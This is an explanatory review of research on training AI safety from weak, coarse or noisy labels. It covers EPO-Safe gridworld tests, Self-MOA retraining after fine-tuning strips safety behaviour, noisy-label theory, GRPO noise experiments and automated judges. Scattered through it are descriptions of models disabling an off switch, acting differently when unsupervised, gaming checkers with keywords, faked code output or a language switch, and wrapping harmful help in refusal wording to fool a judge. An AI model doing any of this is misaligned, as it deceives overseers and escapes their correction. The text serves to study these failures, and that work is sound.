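In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested whether a language model can work out an unstated safety rule from bare warnings. The method, EPO-Safe, keeps the model's weights fixed and records everything the model learns in a short list of written rules, which begins as "Navigate to the target efficiently."

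In each round, the model uses the current rules to plan its actions in several separate attempts, called episodes. A program carries out the plans and reports the visible reward and a warning for each dangerous step. The warning is one bit per step and does not explain what was wrong. The model then reads the record of the round, forms hypotheses about the danger and rewrites the rules. It is never given the true measure of performance, which includes safety.

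Gallego tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in five gridworlds, which are simple games played on a grid. Each condition had three runs, each with three rounds of three episodes. In the main comparison, the model went through the same process without the danger warnings and revised its rules using only the visible reward. The table gives the median hidden score in the final round, with Claude's result before Gemini's.

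| Gridworld | Dangerous action | With warnings | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Pushing a box into a corner, where it stays stuck | 43 / 43 | 35 / 35 |
| Off switch | Pressing a button that prevents interruption | 42 / 14 | 38 / 14 |
| Absent supervisor | Crossing a tile whose penalty is visible only under supervision | 25 / 41 | 17 / 41 |
| Boat race | Going round the track in the wrong direction | 20 / 20 | −10 / 12 |
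| Whisky and gold | Taking an item that makes later moves random | 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 |

Warnings improved the median in four worlds for Claude and two for Gemini. Gemini's off-switch scores are hard to interpret because that world interrupts episodes at random. Gallego's discussion gives a score of 41 for both models in the absent-supervisor world, but the reported median for Claude is 25, with individual runs between 17 and 41. In the boat race, a fixed prompt with no reflection also scored 20. When the model reflected on reward alone in that world, it reasoned its way to abandoning a safe policy, and the warnings mainly prevented this.

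Gallego also wrote five text scenarios with similar hazards and ran five episodes per round. In one, an agent updating a database can replace its whole structure in a single step, which is faster but destroys data. With warnings, both models scored 46 in the final round, compared with 38 for Claude and 37 for Gemini on reward alone. Both models finished all five scenarios without triggering a warning, although in two of them reflection on reward alone did equally well.

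In one of its runs in the side-effects world, Claude drew a specific rule from very little feedback. The scores imply that the first three episodes took 17 steps in total, two of which triggered warnings. From this record the model wrote that pushing the box from the north put it in a dangerous position, while pushing it from the west moved it safely aside. Seventeen bits, one per step, are too few to spell out that rule, so the model must have supplied most of it from its knowledge of how pushing works and used the warnings to choose between possible explanations. Gallego also found that warnings became useless when the description of the world was too brief for the model to work out an alternative route. This too fits the idea that a label selects among hypotheses the learner can already form.

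Claude also wrote rules that were correct but didn't show much understanding. In the off-switch world, it wrote that the button cell was "a dangerous hazard" and planned a route around it. Entering that cell was dangerous because it disabled a means of interrupting the agent, but the rule does not mention interruption. An agent that followed the rule would have no reason to avoid a different way of disabling oversight.

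The model also received more information than "one bit". Each warning stated in English that the action was dangerous, and the instructions asked the model to work out which kinds of action were dangerous. A reward of 0 in GRPO comes with no such explanation. A variant with one signal per episode produced equally safe final behaviour in the three worlds for which Gallego gives figures, but its message stated how many warnings had occurred. The reward-only condition was also at a greater disadvantage than it appears, because its record always read "No safety warnings", even after a dangerous step. This false reassurance could itself have encouraged the model to keep taking risks.

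### The noise test

Gallego then added false alarms, so that each safe step triggered a warning with probability p. At p = 0.5, Claude's hidden score fell by an average of 15% across the five gridworlds. The score was unchanged in the off-switch and whisky worlds, 19% lower in the side-effects world and 59% lower in the absent-supervisor world. In the boat race, the score was lowest at p = 0.05, where it turned negative, and it recovered at higher noise levels. Gallego suggests that occasional false alarms misled the model, while frequent ones prompted it to look for warnings that recurred in several episodes.

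The average makes the method look more robust than it was. In the side-effects world, the score fell 19%, from 43 to 35, which is what the unsafe direct route earns. The absent-supervisor score fell to 17, the same as for a model with a fixed prompt and no feedback. In both worlds, noise removed the whole benefit of the warnings. Of the other three, the boat race was safe by default and the whisky world could be solved from the visible reward, so only the off-switch world shows the model learning from the warnings despite heavy noise. The 59% fall in the absent-supervisor world is measured from a noise-free score of 41. Measured from the main experiment's median of 25, it would be 32%.

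The false alarms were random, and Gallego told the model that warnings might be unreliable. The test did not include missed harm, which Gallego expects to be more damaging because it leaves nothing for the model to notice.

EPO-Safe supports the premise of the elicitation view, that a language model can use a great deal of prior knowledge to interpret a coarse safety signal. It does not test whether reinforcement learning also draws on that knowledge. In EPO-Safe, the model reads the warnings and reasons about their cause, whereas in GRPO the verdict only changes the probabilities of responses that the model has already written. A rule that never influences those responses therefore cannot be reinforced. Both of Gallego's models were finished commercial systems, so some of their knowledge of danger may have come from earlier safety training.

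### Removing safety behaviour and training it back

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), Saha, Halder and colleagues trained the weights of four chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' safety behaviour by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then applied Self-MOA, which repeatedly generates harmful prompts that the current model answers badly, disguises their intent and collects several responses to each. Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, scores the responses for safety, and another model scores them for helpfulness. Self-MOA uses these scores to pair better responses with worse ones, then trains the model on the pairs with a variant of DPO, giving safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness 0.01.

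On prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, the trained models scored 41.2% better for safety than after the reset, and 17.1% better than models trained by the same algorithm on about 70,000 human-labelled comparisons. On SALAD-Bench, a large collection of safety questions, the advantage over human-labelled data was 12.3%. Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less training data, not counting the labels used to build the two judges. It also chose prompts to target each model's current weaknesses, while the human-labelled set was fixed, so the two methods differed in more than the source of their labels.

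The elicitation view depends on what the reset removed. Saha and colleagues found that the reset changed average performance on four general benchmarks by less than 1%, so the models kept their general abilities, but these benchmarks do not measure knowledge of harm. The models probably kept most of that knowledge too, since they had learned to give harmful answers, not to forget why they were harmful. If so, automated scores were enough to make the models use that knowledge again.

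But the reset may not have fully removed the refusal habit either. Qi and colleagues found that six steps of harmful fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals, with the largest changes in the first few tokens. If the reset changed Saha and colleagues' models in a similar way, it would have suppressed the old habit, and later training might only have restored it. Human raters gave the reset models between 2.1 and 3.0 out of 5 for safety, so some safe behaviour had survived. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test whether each model could classify requests as harmful before the reset, after it and after retraining.

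Saha and colleagues evaluated the models with a different safety classifier and a different helpfulness model from those used in training, which makes it less likely that training had exploited one judge's quirks. Two automated classifiers may still share a weakness, such as a preference for the wording of refusals. The human ratings are less favourable. Self-MOA averaged 7.9% higher for safety than the human-labelled baseline, but it scored lower on two of the four models. The whole advantage came from Gemma-2, where it scored 3.20 against the baseline's 2.13. Across the other three models, it averaged 3.60 against 3.61. The raters saw only 30 prompts per model, and one person rated each response.

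Self-MOA also does not test binary rewards, because its judges gave graded scores. Saha and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests. They did measure helpfulness on safe prompts, and it was 4.1% lower than after the reset.

### Whether harm is the easiest hypothesis

Even if a model has a concept of harm, a reward will select it only if it is the easiest hypothesis that fits the labels. A simple Bayesian calculation illustrates the problem, although gradient descent does not literally work this way. Suppose the learner is choosing between "refuse if the request is harmful" and some refusal habit:

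odds after training = odds before training × P(labels | harm rule) / P(labels | refusal habit)

If the two rules predict the same label for every training prompt, the ratio is 1, and the odds don't change however many labels the learner receives. As with the three refusal policies compared earlier, only prompts for which the rules predict different labels can change the result. When such prompts are available, very few labels are needed to reverse the learner's preference. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the habit and one label in ten is wrong. Each correct label on one of these prompts then multiplies the odds in favour of the harm rule by nine, so four more correct labels than wrong ones are enough.

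It is not clear which rule is easier for a language model to learn at first. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, changed only a model's output layer, which turns its activations into probabilities for the next token. This change eliminated unsafe responses and removed nearly all the difference between the base model and the fully trained one in the first ten or so tokens. A refusal habit is therefore easy to learn, as the shallow-alignment view would predict. The same result could support the elicitation view if the altered model still answered harmless requests, because an output layer can separate two kinds of request only if the activations beneath it already differ. The drop in unsafe responses doesn't establish that it did, because a model that refused everything would show the same drop.

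Some evidence suggests that training can favour a broad concept over a narrow habit. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It reports that models can learn only the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. If a general concept of bad behaviour is that accessible, a general concept of harm may be too. But refusing everything is an even more general rule than refusing what is harmful, so a preference for general solutions does not guarantee that a model will learn to recognise harm.

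It would count against the elicitation view if a model could reliably tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes when asked, but training it on accurate binary labels for both did not improve its d′. The reward would have failed to connect the model's knowledge to the labels, even though both were present. It would also count against the view if models that had never read about a type of harm learned to recognise it from the same labels as quickly as models that had, since pretraining would then have contributed nothing.

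The preference-trained Qwen3-VL-4B comes close to the first case, because it kept overlooking hazards that it could recognise when given a written policy. The outcome-only reward did better, but only after supervised fine-tuning.

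## The view that the outcome depends on how the labels err

The shallow-alignment and elicitation views mostly concern what a safety label can teach when it is correct. Real judges make mistakes, and on the third view the result of training depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Much of the theory behind this view comes from research on classifiers and is older than GRPO.

### Labels flipped at random

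In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) study how to train a two-class classifier when some labels have been randomly flipped. They assume that the chance of a flip depends only on the true class. In safety terms, the judge labels every safe response harmful with the same probability *a*, and every harmful response safe with the same probability *b*. If *a* + *b* < 1, the noisy labels still contain enough information to find the best classifier. Youden's index is *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, so this condition means *J* > 0.

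To see why, let s be the true probability that a response is safe, given what the learner can observe about it. The judge accepts the response with probability

s̃ = (1 − a)s + b(1 − s) = b + Js

If J is positive, s̃ increases linearly with s, so the noise preserves the ranking of responses by how likely they are to be safe. It only moves the threshold between safe and unsafe, from s = ½ to s̃ = (1 − a + b)/2. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a classifier using this new threshold on the noisy labels matches the best classifier for the true ones.

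If a judge accepts 95% of safe responses and 15% of harmful ones, then a is 0.05, b is 0.15, J is 0.80, and the correct threshold is 0.55. A learner that kept the usual threshold of 0.5 would classify a response as safe whenever s exceeded about 0.44 rather than 0.5, a small error. But if the judge accepted 60% of harmful responses, s̃ would never fall below 0.60, and the uncorrected learner would classify everything as safe even though J was still 0.35. Labels with a positive J therefore contain information about which responses are harmful, but ordinary training may not recover it.

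The correction requires knowing the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this as a bottleneck for most such methods and proposes one that doesn't need the rates. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by cross-validation, and on an artificial dataset their methods exceeded 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped. Noise also increases the amount of data required. The main term in their error bound is inversely proportional to J and, for linear classifiers, to the square root of the number of examples, so a learner would need about 16 times as many labels from a judge with a J of 0.2 as from one with a J of 0.8 to get the same guarantee.

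### Labels that merge different cases

Collecting more examples averages out random errors in the labels but does not remove their coarseness. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2021) studies a labeller that knows the exact category of each example but reports only a group of categories that contains it. The grouping can vary from one example to the next. The paper proves that a learner can recover averages over the exact categories if the groupings preserve enough information, meaning that whenever two populations differ in their mix of exact categories, their coarse labels differ by at least a fraction α of that difference. The number of labels needed then grows in proportion to k⁴/α², where k is the number of categories.

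Suppose there are three categories of response: refusals, helpful safe answers and harmful answers. A safe/unsafe judge always gives the first two the same label. A model that only refuses and a model that only gives helpful safe answers therefore receive identical labels, so α is zero and no number of labels can distinguish the two models. Fotakis and colleagues give this kind of split, into two large groups, as an example of a grouping that loses the exact labels.

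A second coarse label can fix the problem. Suppose the developer applies the safe/unsafe judge to a random half of the responses and checks the other half only for refusal. Each label merges two of the three categories, but together they have an α of ½. Developers who penalise refusals of harmless requests are in effect adding this second label. Adding more safe/unsafe labels, however accurate, would not have the same effect.

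### When a learner outdoes its labeller

Many of a judge's errors are not random either. A judge that falls for a cover story will probably fall for the same story again. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat a weak labeller's output as a fixed function of the example, so some examples simply have the wrong label every time. They prove that a stronger learner can still outdo its labeller under three conditions:

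- The labeller is wrong on fewer than half of the examples in each class.
- Wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. Formally, if U is any sufficiently large set of wrongly labelled examples that the learner could single out, its neighbours must make up more than c times as large a share of the correctly labelled examples as U does of the wrongly labelled ones.
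- The learner usually gives an example the same label as its neighbours.

Under these conditions, a learner that copies one of the labeller's mistakes must also contradict many correct labels, so it can fit the labels better by ignoring the mistake.

In a simple example, a judge labels 100 harmful responses, made up of ten groups of ten paraphrases, and wrongly accepts 20 of them. A learner must then give every response in a group the same label. If the errors are spread evenly, two to a group, the learner fits the labels best by calling every group harmful, and it is right about all 100 responses. If the errors fill two groups, it fits the labels perfectly by calling those two safe and the other eight harmful, and it is wrong about 20 responses. The judge misses 20% of the harmful responses in both cases, but in the second its mistakes might all concern one subject, such as the financial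 manipulation of elderly people.

The learner's representation determines which examples count as neighbours. Lang and colleagues describe a labeller that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A learner that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, while one that uses a pretrained model's sentence representations improves on it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on their proof and attributes the correction to "overlap" examples in the training data. If a language model represents harmful responses close together regardless of wording, as the elicitation view suggests, it could correct scattered errors in the same way.

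### Youden's index in GRPO

Rad and colleagues apply these error rates to reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, suppose the model writes a harmful response with probability p and a safe one otherwise. The judge again accepts safe responses at the rate 1 − a and harmful ones at the rate b. The average reward is then

q = (1 − a) − Jp

and, because each reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO's normalisation, a safe response has an average advantage of (1 − a − q)/σ and a harmful one has (b − q)/σ. The difference between them is

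(1 − a − b)/σ = J/σ

Suppose half of the model's responses are harmful. With the judge whose J is 0.80, the average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.497, so safe responses have an average advantage of +0.80 and harmful ones have −0.80. The gap is 1.61, compared with 2 for a perfect judge.

If a single logit controls the choice between safe and harmful, the gap moves that logit by an average of −p(1 − p)J/σ, and a change in the logit changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p). With a learning rate of η, this gives

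dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, harmful responses become rarer until they disappear. If it is negative, they become more common until they replace the safe ones, and if it is zero, there is no systematic change. GRPO compares responses with one another, so it doesn't need the corrected threshold that a classifier needs. Even a judge that accepts 60% of harmful responses still favours safe responses if it accepts 95% of them.

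Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of training. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That is a fair approximation in the middle of training, but the equation gives a much longer delay once harmful responses are rare. The table shows the equation's solution for each stage, with time in units of 1/η.

| Share of harmful responses | Perfect judge | Judge with J = 0.80 | Ratio |
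|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 10% | 5.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| From 10% to 1% | 14.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 43.5 | 251 | 5.8 |

The delay comes from false alarms. When 1% of responses are harmful, the judge rejects eight or nine of the ten harmful responses in a thousand and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so about 85% of its rejections are mistakes. A judge that accepted every safe response and 20% of harmful ones would also have a J of 0.80, but the last stage would take only 49 units. This agrees with the long-run rates derived by Rad and colleagues, where harm declines as 1/t if there are any false alarms and as 1/t² if there are none.

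Noise can also change the final outcome. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which pulls the model towards a reference version of itself. Rad and colleagues show that the rate of harmful responses then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that this rate depends on the judge. Suppose the reference model gives harmful responses to a prompt 30% of the time, and the penalty is set so that training with a perfect judge would reduce this to 2.2%. Training with the judge with a J of 0.80 would reduce it to about 4.1%.

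### Responses that the model never writes

If p is exactly 1, the model never writes a safe response to the prompt and so cannot earn a reward for one. The equation then gives no change, whatever the judge's quality. Rad and colleagues infer that this kind of training changes how often a model uses the abilities it already has, but does not reliably add new ones. Very rare responses are nearly as hard to reinforce as absent ones, much like the recoveries from harmful openings that Qi and colleagues discuss.

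The same limit restricts the damage from wrong labels. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "active" wrong labels, which reward a wrong answer the model can produce and so teach it, from "inactive" ones, which reward an answer the model cannot produce and so waste the training example. Likewise, a safety judge's tendency to misjudge a certain kind of response does no harm during training until the model writes a response of that kind.

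The theory also predicts how the mix changes among responses that the judge accepts equally often, where a coarse label doesn't favour one over another. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a response type grows only if its share of the safe responses exceeds the sum of the squares of all such shares, and the most common type eventually takes over. Suppose refusals make up 20% of a model's safe responses to a prompt, and eight kinds of helpful answer make up 10% each. The sum of squares is 0.04 + 8 × 0.01 = 0.12, so refusals grow and every kind of helpful answer shrinks, even though 80% of the safe responses were helpful at the start.

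This could help explain why Qwen3-4B came to refuse nearly everything under a binary safety reward, since refusals tend to be alike and helpful answers vary. A judge that favoured refusals would have the same effect. The prediction also assumes that the probability of each type of response can be adjusted separately, but a language model's parameters affect many types at once.

Like Young's theorem, the equations treat each prompt separately, so they do not describe which features of a prompt the model learns to rely on.

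### Experiments with wrong rewards

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the verdicts on its programs. The model solved about 12.8% of test problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with a perfect judge, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, 13.4% with a J of zero and 0.16% with a J of −0.1. As they had predicted, training improved the model when J was positive and made it worse when J was negative. The runs were too short to show whether the models trained on noisy verdicts would eventually match the one trained with a perfect judge.

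With J fixed at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when the judge's only mistake was to reject correct programs, and 14.6% when its only mistake was to accept wrong ones. Rad and colleagues link this difference to their long-run rates, but those rates favour the second judge. The advantage gap at the start of training, J/σ, explains the result better. When only 12.8% of programs are correct, it is 1.56 for the first judge and 0.68 for the second, because the first judge's acceptances are rare and always right. Safety training often starts with mostly safe responses, in which case, by the same formula, labelling safe responses as harmful is the greater obstacle.

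Other experiments seem to conflict on how much noise GRPO can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found little loss when up to 30% of verdicts were wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level of noise and argued that earlier, more optimistic results came from faulty data. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, got both kinds of result by varying the model and the task. The table also includes the experiment by Yang and colleagues with inactive labels.

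| Study | Source of the errors | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Every test result in a random share of groups is flipped, with a new draw each time | Qwen3-8B, short Python problems | 2.0 points below clean training at 30% |
| Zhu and Kang | A fixed share of problems have a wrong reference answer, taken from a model's own mistakes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 1.5% below clean training at 10%, 9.8% below at 100% |
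| Rahman and colleagues | A fixed share of problems have the model's most frequent wrong answer as the reference | Qwen and Llama models; mathematics, science and graph problems | Mostly close to clean training up to 30%; some models and tasks decline from 50%, others hold up to 70% |
| Yang and colleagues | A fixed share of problems have a reference answer the model is unlikely to produce | Qwen3-4B, 800 mathematics problems | Average score of 44.5 at 10%, 38.7 at 30% and 36.1 at 50%, from 24.8 before training |

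Some of the disagreement is only about emphasis. Zhu and Kang's largest losses occur when every label is wrong, and their loss at 10% noise is small. Plesner and colleagues also saw a steep decline beyond 30% noise, with the best score 8 points below clean training at 40% and 30 points below at 50%. They tested on only 90 problems, so their estimates are also uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference from clean training runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

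Zhu and Kang's complaint about data concerns an experiment by Shao and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that eight were right, often because the problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. This criticism does not apply to Plesner and colleagues, who introduced their errors into the results of real program tests.

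A more important difference is whether the errors persisted. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, about 33 times in 260 steps by their settings. At 30% noise, the chance that most of the verdicts on any one problem were wrong is below 1%. Averaged over the draws, flipping a whole group with probability p multiplies its advantages by 1 − 2p, which is J when both error rates are p. The direction is therefore correct on average for every problem. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, a wrong answer stayed wrong throughout, so the signal on those problems was consistently misleading. The wrong answers came from a model's own mistakes, so they were also easy to reproduce, and the average training reward was 149% higher than with correct answers.

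Flipping results for whole groups is also an unusually mild form of noise, because it either reverses the order of the responses or leaves it unchanged, whereas separate errors on individual responses scramble it. With 10% noise, Qwen3-8B's best score was about 0.89 when Plesner and colleagues flipped results for whole groups and about 0.86 when they flipped them for individual responses, compared with 0.90 when trained without noise. Most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs.

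But persistent errors do not always cause much damage. Rahman and colleagues also used fixed wrong answers that came from the model, and Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse once 50% of the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Further pretraining on mathematics, then fine-tuning on worked reasoning, enabled a Llama model to improve even with 70% of the labels wrong.

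Yang and colleagues offer a formula that could account for such differences. In their analysis, the correct answer gains on the wrong one early in training if the share of wrong labels is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much learning a correct answer to one problem helps with another. If G_c and G_n are equal, the limit is 50% when γ is 1 and 33% when γ is 0.5. A model with relevant pretraining may have a higher γ, because it learns methods that transfer between problems. The formula assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong one.

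### What carries over to safety

The result about J follows from the way GRPO compares responses, so it should hold for safety rewards if the assumptions about errors hold. The 30% figure is much less likely to transfer because it depends on the model, the task and the pattern of errors. It also describes average benchmark scores, whereas a developer may care more about the last 1% of harmful responses, which false alarms make especially slow to remove. The closest safety experiment is Gallego's noise test of EPO-Safe, but EPO-Safe does not train the model's weights.

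Wrong labels also do less damage in mathematics than in safety training, because a valid method solves many problems and correct labels on some of them help with the others. Refusing works on every harmful prompt and requires no method. In Yang and colleagues' terms, γ could be high for refusing and low for recognising harm.

Human labelling errors are probably a better guide to safety training than artificial noise is. Zhu and Kang checked 600 items from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A method that adjusts rewards for known error rates did not reliably help, and Zhu and Kang note that it assumes errors are random, while real errors depend on the question. Some of the errors came from ambiguous questions, and borderline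 safety requests are often ambiguous too.

### One index for many kinds of harm

The main weakness of the theory is that it uses a single J and so assumes the judge accepts all harmful responses equally often. Lang and colleagues reject this assumption for weak labellers, and it also fits an automated judge badly. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text accepts some kinds of harmful response nearly always and others hardly ever, so a 15% acceptance rate is an average over whatever the model currently writes.

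Suppose 90% of a model's harmful responses are openly harmful, and the judge accepts 6% of these. The other 10% are disguised, for example as fiction, and the judge accepts 96% of those. Overall, it accepts 15% of harmful responses and 95% of safe ones, so J is 0.80 as before. J is 0.89 for open harm alone but −0.01 for disguised harm. As training removes open harm, disguised harm makes up more of what is left. When it makes up half, J has fallen to 0.44, and when only disguised harm remains, the equation predicts that harm will slowly increase. A developer who measured J before training would have expected harm to disappear.

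Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training. In that case their equation still gives the direction at each moment, but the starting value of J no longer determines the outcome. Their experiments used fixed rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy verifiers, cites separate work on models that game their verifiers and on whether errors within a GRPO group are independent.

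Plesner and colleagues saw a possible case of this when they replaced program tests with language-model judges. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results. With the larger judge, Qwen3-8B reached a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with clean training. With the smaller judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The researchers did only one run with each judge and did not identify which mistakes the model had learned to exploit.

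Averaging can hide differences among safe responses too. Suppose half of a model's safe responses are refusals and half are helpful answers, and the judge accepts 99% of the refusals but 91% of the helpful answers. J is still 0.80. Harmful responses would disappear as the theory predicts, but refusals would also be rewarded more often than helpful answers.

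## Do automated judges mistake refusal wording for safety?

Most refusals are safe, so a judge can score well by accepting anything that reads like a refusal. Its mistakes would then share refusal wording, which a model in training could learn to produce. Most of the theory about J assumes that verdicts are flipped at random, in which case the mistakes have no shared feature for a model to learn.

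### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* calls a systematic wrong acceptance "exploitable" when the model can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

The survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task for which a program can always find the right answer, and introduced chosen errors into the program's checks. Random errors and systematic false alarms mostly slowed training. In one extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. In response, the Qwen model started answering in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to confuse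 the language detector.

Systematic wrong acceptances did more damage. One checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3% with the first and 0.6% with the second, compared with 85.6% for a checker that made no mistakes. The results differed because of what the model wrote along with each word. "Certainly" can introduce a properly worked sum, and once the model always used it, learning stalled because every response earned the full reward. With "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the output.

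Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger. They repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to make accuracy level off too early. When the conditional advantage was negative, common phrases made accuracy collapse and rare phrases died out.

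By this measure, refusal wording should behave like "Certainly". It is common in the responses of any model that has had some safety training, and most responses to harmful prompts that contain it are safe. A judge that accepted every response with refusal wording would therefore be more likely to stall safety training than to reverse it. This is an extrapolation from experiments on arithmetic, which also suggest that the judge's initial error rate would be a poor predictor of the damage to training. The arithmetic checker made fewer errors at the start when it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with the one-sided checker ended up worse.

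### An illustration with three kinds of response

Suppose a model gives three different responses to a harmful prompt: a refusal, openly harmful help, and the same help surrounded by the wording of a refusal.

| Kind of response | Share at start | Judge accepts | Advantage | Advantage if the judge accepts 98% of disguised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real refusal | 30% | 98% | +1.28 | +1.13 |
| Open harm | 60% | 5% | −0.65 | −0.75 |
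| Harm behind refusal wording | 10% | 40% | +0.07 | +1.13 |

The average reward is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.364. The judge accepts 10% of harmful responses overall, so J is 0.88, which looks excellent. But disguised harm has a positive advantage because GRPO rewards responses that score above the average, and its reward of 0.40 does. The average is low because most of the responses are open harm.

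For simplicity, suppose that each kind's share grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage. Disguised harm then grows until the average reward passes 0.40, and shrinks after that. It grows very little, from 10% to 10.04% of responses, or to about 10.6% if each kind has its own logit, as in the equations of Rad and colleagues. Its slow decline afterwards matters more. By the time harmful responses of both kinds are down to 1% of the total, nearly two-thirds of them are disguised, compared with one in seven at the start, and J has fallen to about 0.7.

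The last column changes one number, so that the judge accepts disguised harm as often as real refusals. J is still 0.80. Both kinds of response now have the same advantage, so training favors neither. Open harm disappears, disguised harm grows from 10% of responses to 25%, and refusals make up the other 75%. The average reward is 0.98. Disguised harm would eventually replace real refusals if the judge accepted it even slightly more often.

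The final outcome here depends on how the judge treats real refusals compared with their closest harmful imitation, and a developer would have to measure that separately from J.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

In the second version of the example the model still became safer, since harmful responses fell from 70% to 25%. Reward can also rise while good responses become rarer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which this happens, for a judge that accepts every good response and also some bad ones. Let p be the share of responses that the judge accepts, and q the share of those accepted responses that are bad. Good responses then make up p(1 − q) of the total. Writing ṗ and q̇ for rates of change, their share changes at the rate

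(1 − q)ṗ − pq̇

The first term is the gain from having more responses accepted, and the second is the loss as bad responses make up a larger share of the accepted ones. Reward rises while correctness falls when ṗ is positive and pq̇ is greater than (1 − q)ṗ. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while q, the bad share of accepted responses, rises from 20% to 40%, the share of all responses that are good and accepted drops from 40% to 36%.

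To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues take the average score function, here for whole responses, of three groups: good responses (s_G), wrongly accepted ones (s_H) and rejected ones (s_N). The share q grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

They call the first term leakage. It is positive when a change that favours good responses over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over good ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same, so a model that already exploits the judge comes under more pressure to continue. Negative leakage can outweigh that pressure.

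Real refusals and harmful responses worded as refusals share many words, so training that promotes one probably promotes the other. This alone would not increase q, which would rise only if each update promoted the harmful responses more than the real refusals.

### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot detect the problem from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. Suppose that in one case all the accepted responses are good, and in another some of them are bad, but the judge gives the same verdicts in both. Training uses only the verdicts, so the two cases produce identical records. Any alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

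Knowing that some accepted responses are bad does not solve this, because the record fits different sets of bad responses equally well. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record, such as a KL penalty, is guaranteed to reduce wrongly accepted responses without also reducing good ones.

These results concern guarantees for someone who knows nothing about the task except the judge's verdicts. Anyone who reads a response that apologises and then gives harmful instructions can see what is wrong with it, but they are using information the judge did not provide. Moya and colleagues call this kind of check, which reveals whether an accepted response was good, an audit.

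Simply training against the bad responses that audits find may also suppress good responses that resemble them. In safety training, this could suppress real refusals. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Acceptance keeps rising as fast as before, so any probability the correction takes from wrongly accepted responses goes to good ones. The proof requires that the audits cover the bad responses the model actually writes and that the correction is strong enough to overcome the pressure from the reward.

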